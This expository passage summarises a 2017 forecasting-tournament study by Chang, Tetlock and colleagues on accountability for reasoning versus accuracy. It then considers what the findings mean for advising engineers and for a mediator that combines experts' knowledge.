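Overseers hold both machines and people to account, including the experts who supply a mediator's premises. Behavioural researchers had warned that holding people accountable for results tends to worsen their judgment. Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested this in a ten-month forecasting tournament and published the results in 2017. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be held accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both, or neither.

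Forecasters who were held accountable did better than those who were not. Those accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. However, forecasters accountable for their reasoning shared knowledge more usefully, which made observers of their work more accurate. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for reasoning, and shared knowledge better than those accountable only for accuracy.

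Accountability for outcomes would probably teach an engineer who advises on one bridge much less than it teaches a forecaster in a ten-month tournament. The forecaster keeps finding out which forecasts were right and can adjust, while the engineer may wait decades to learn whether the advice was sound. The benefit to observers matters more for a mediator, because it has to combine what several people know and can use an engineer's reasons only if the engineer writes them down.
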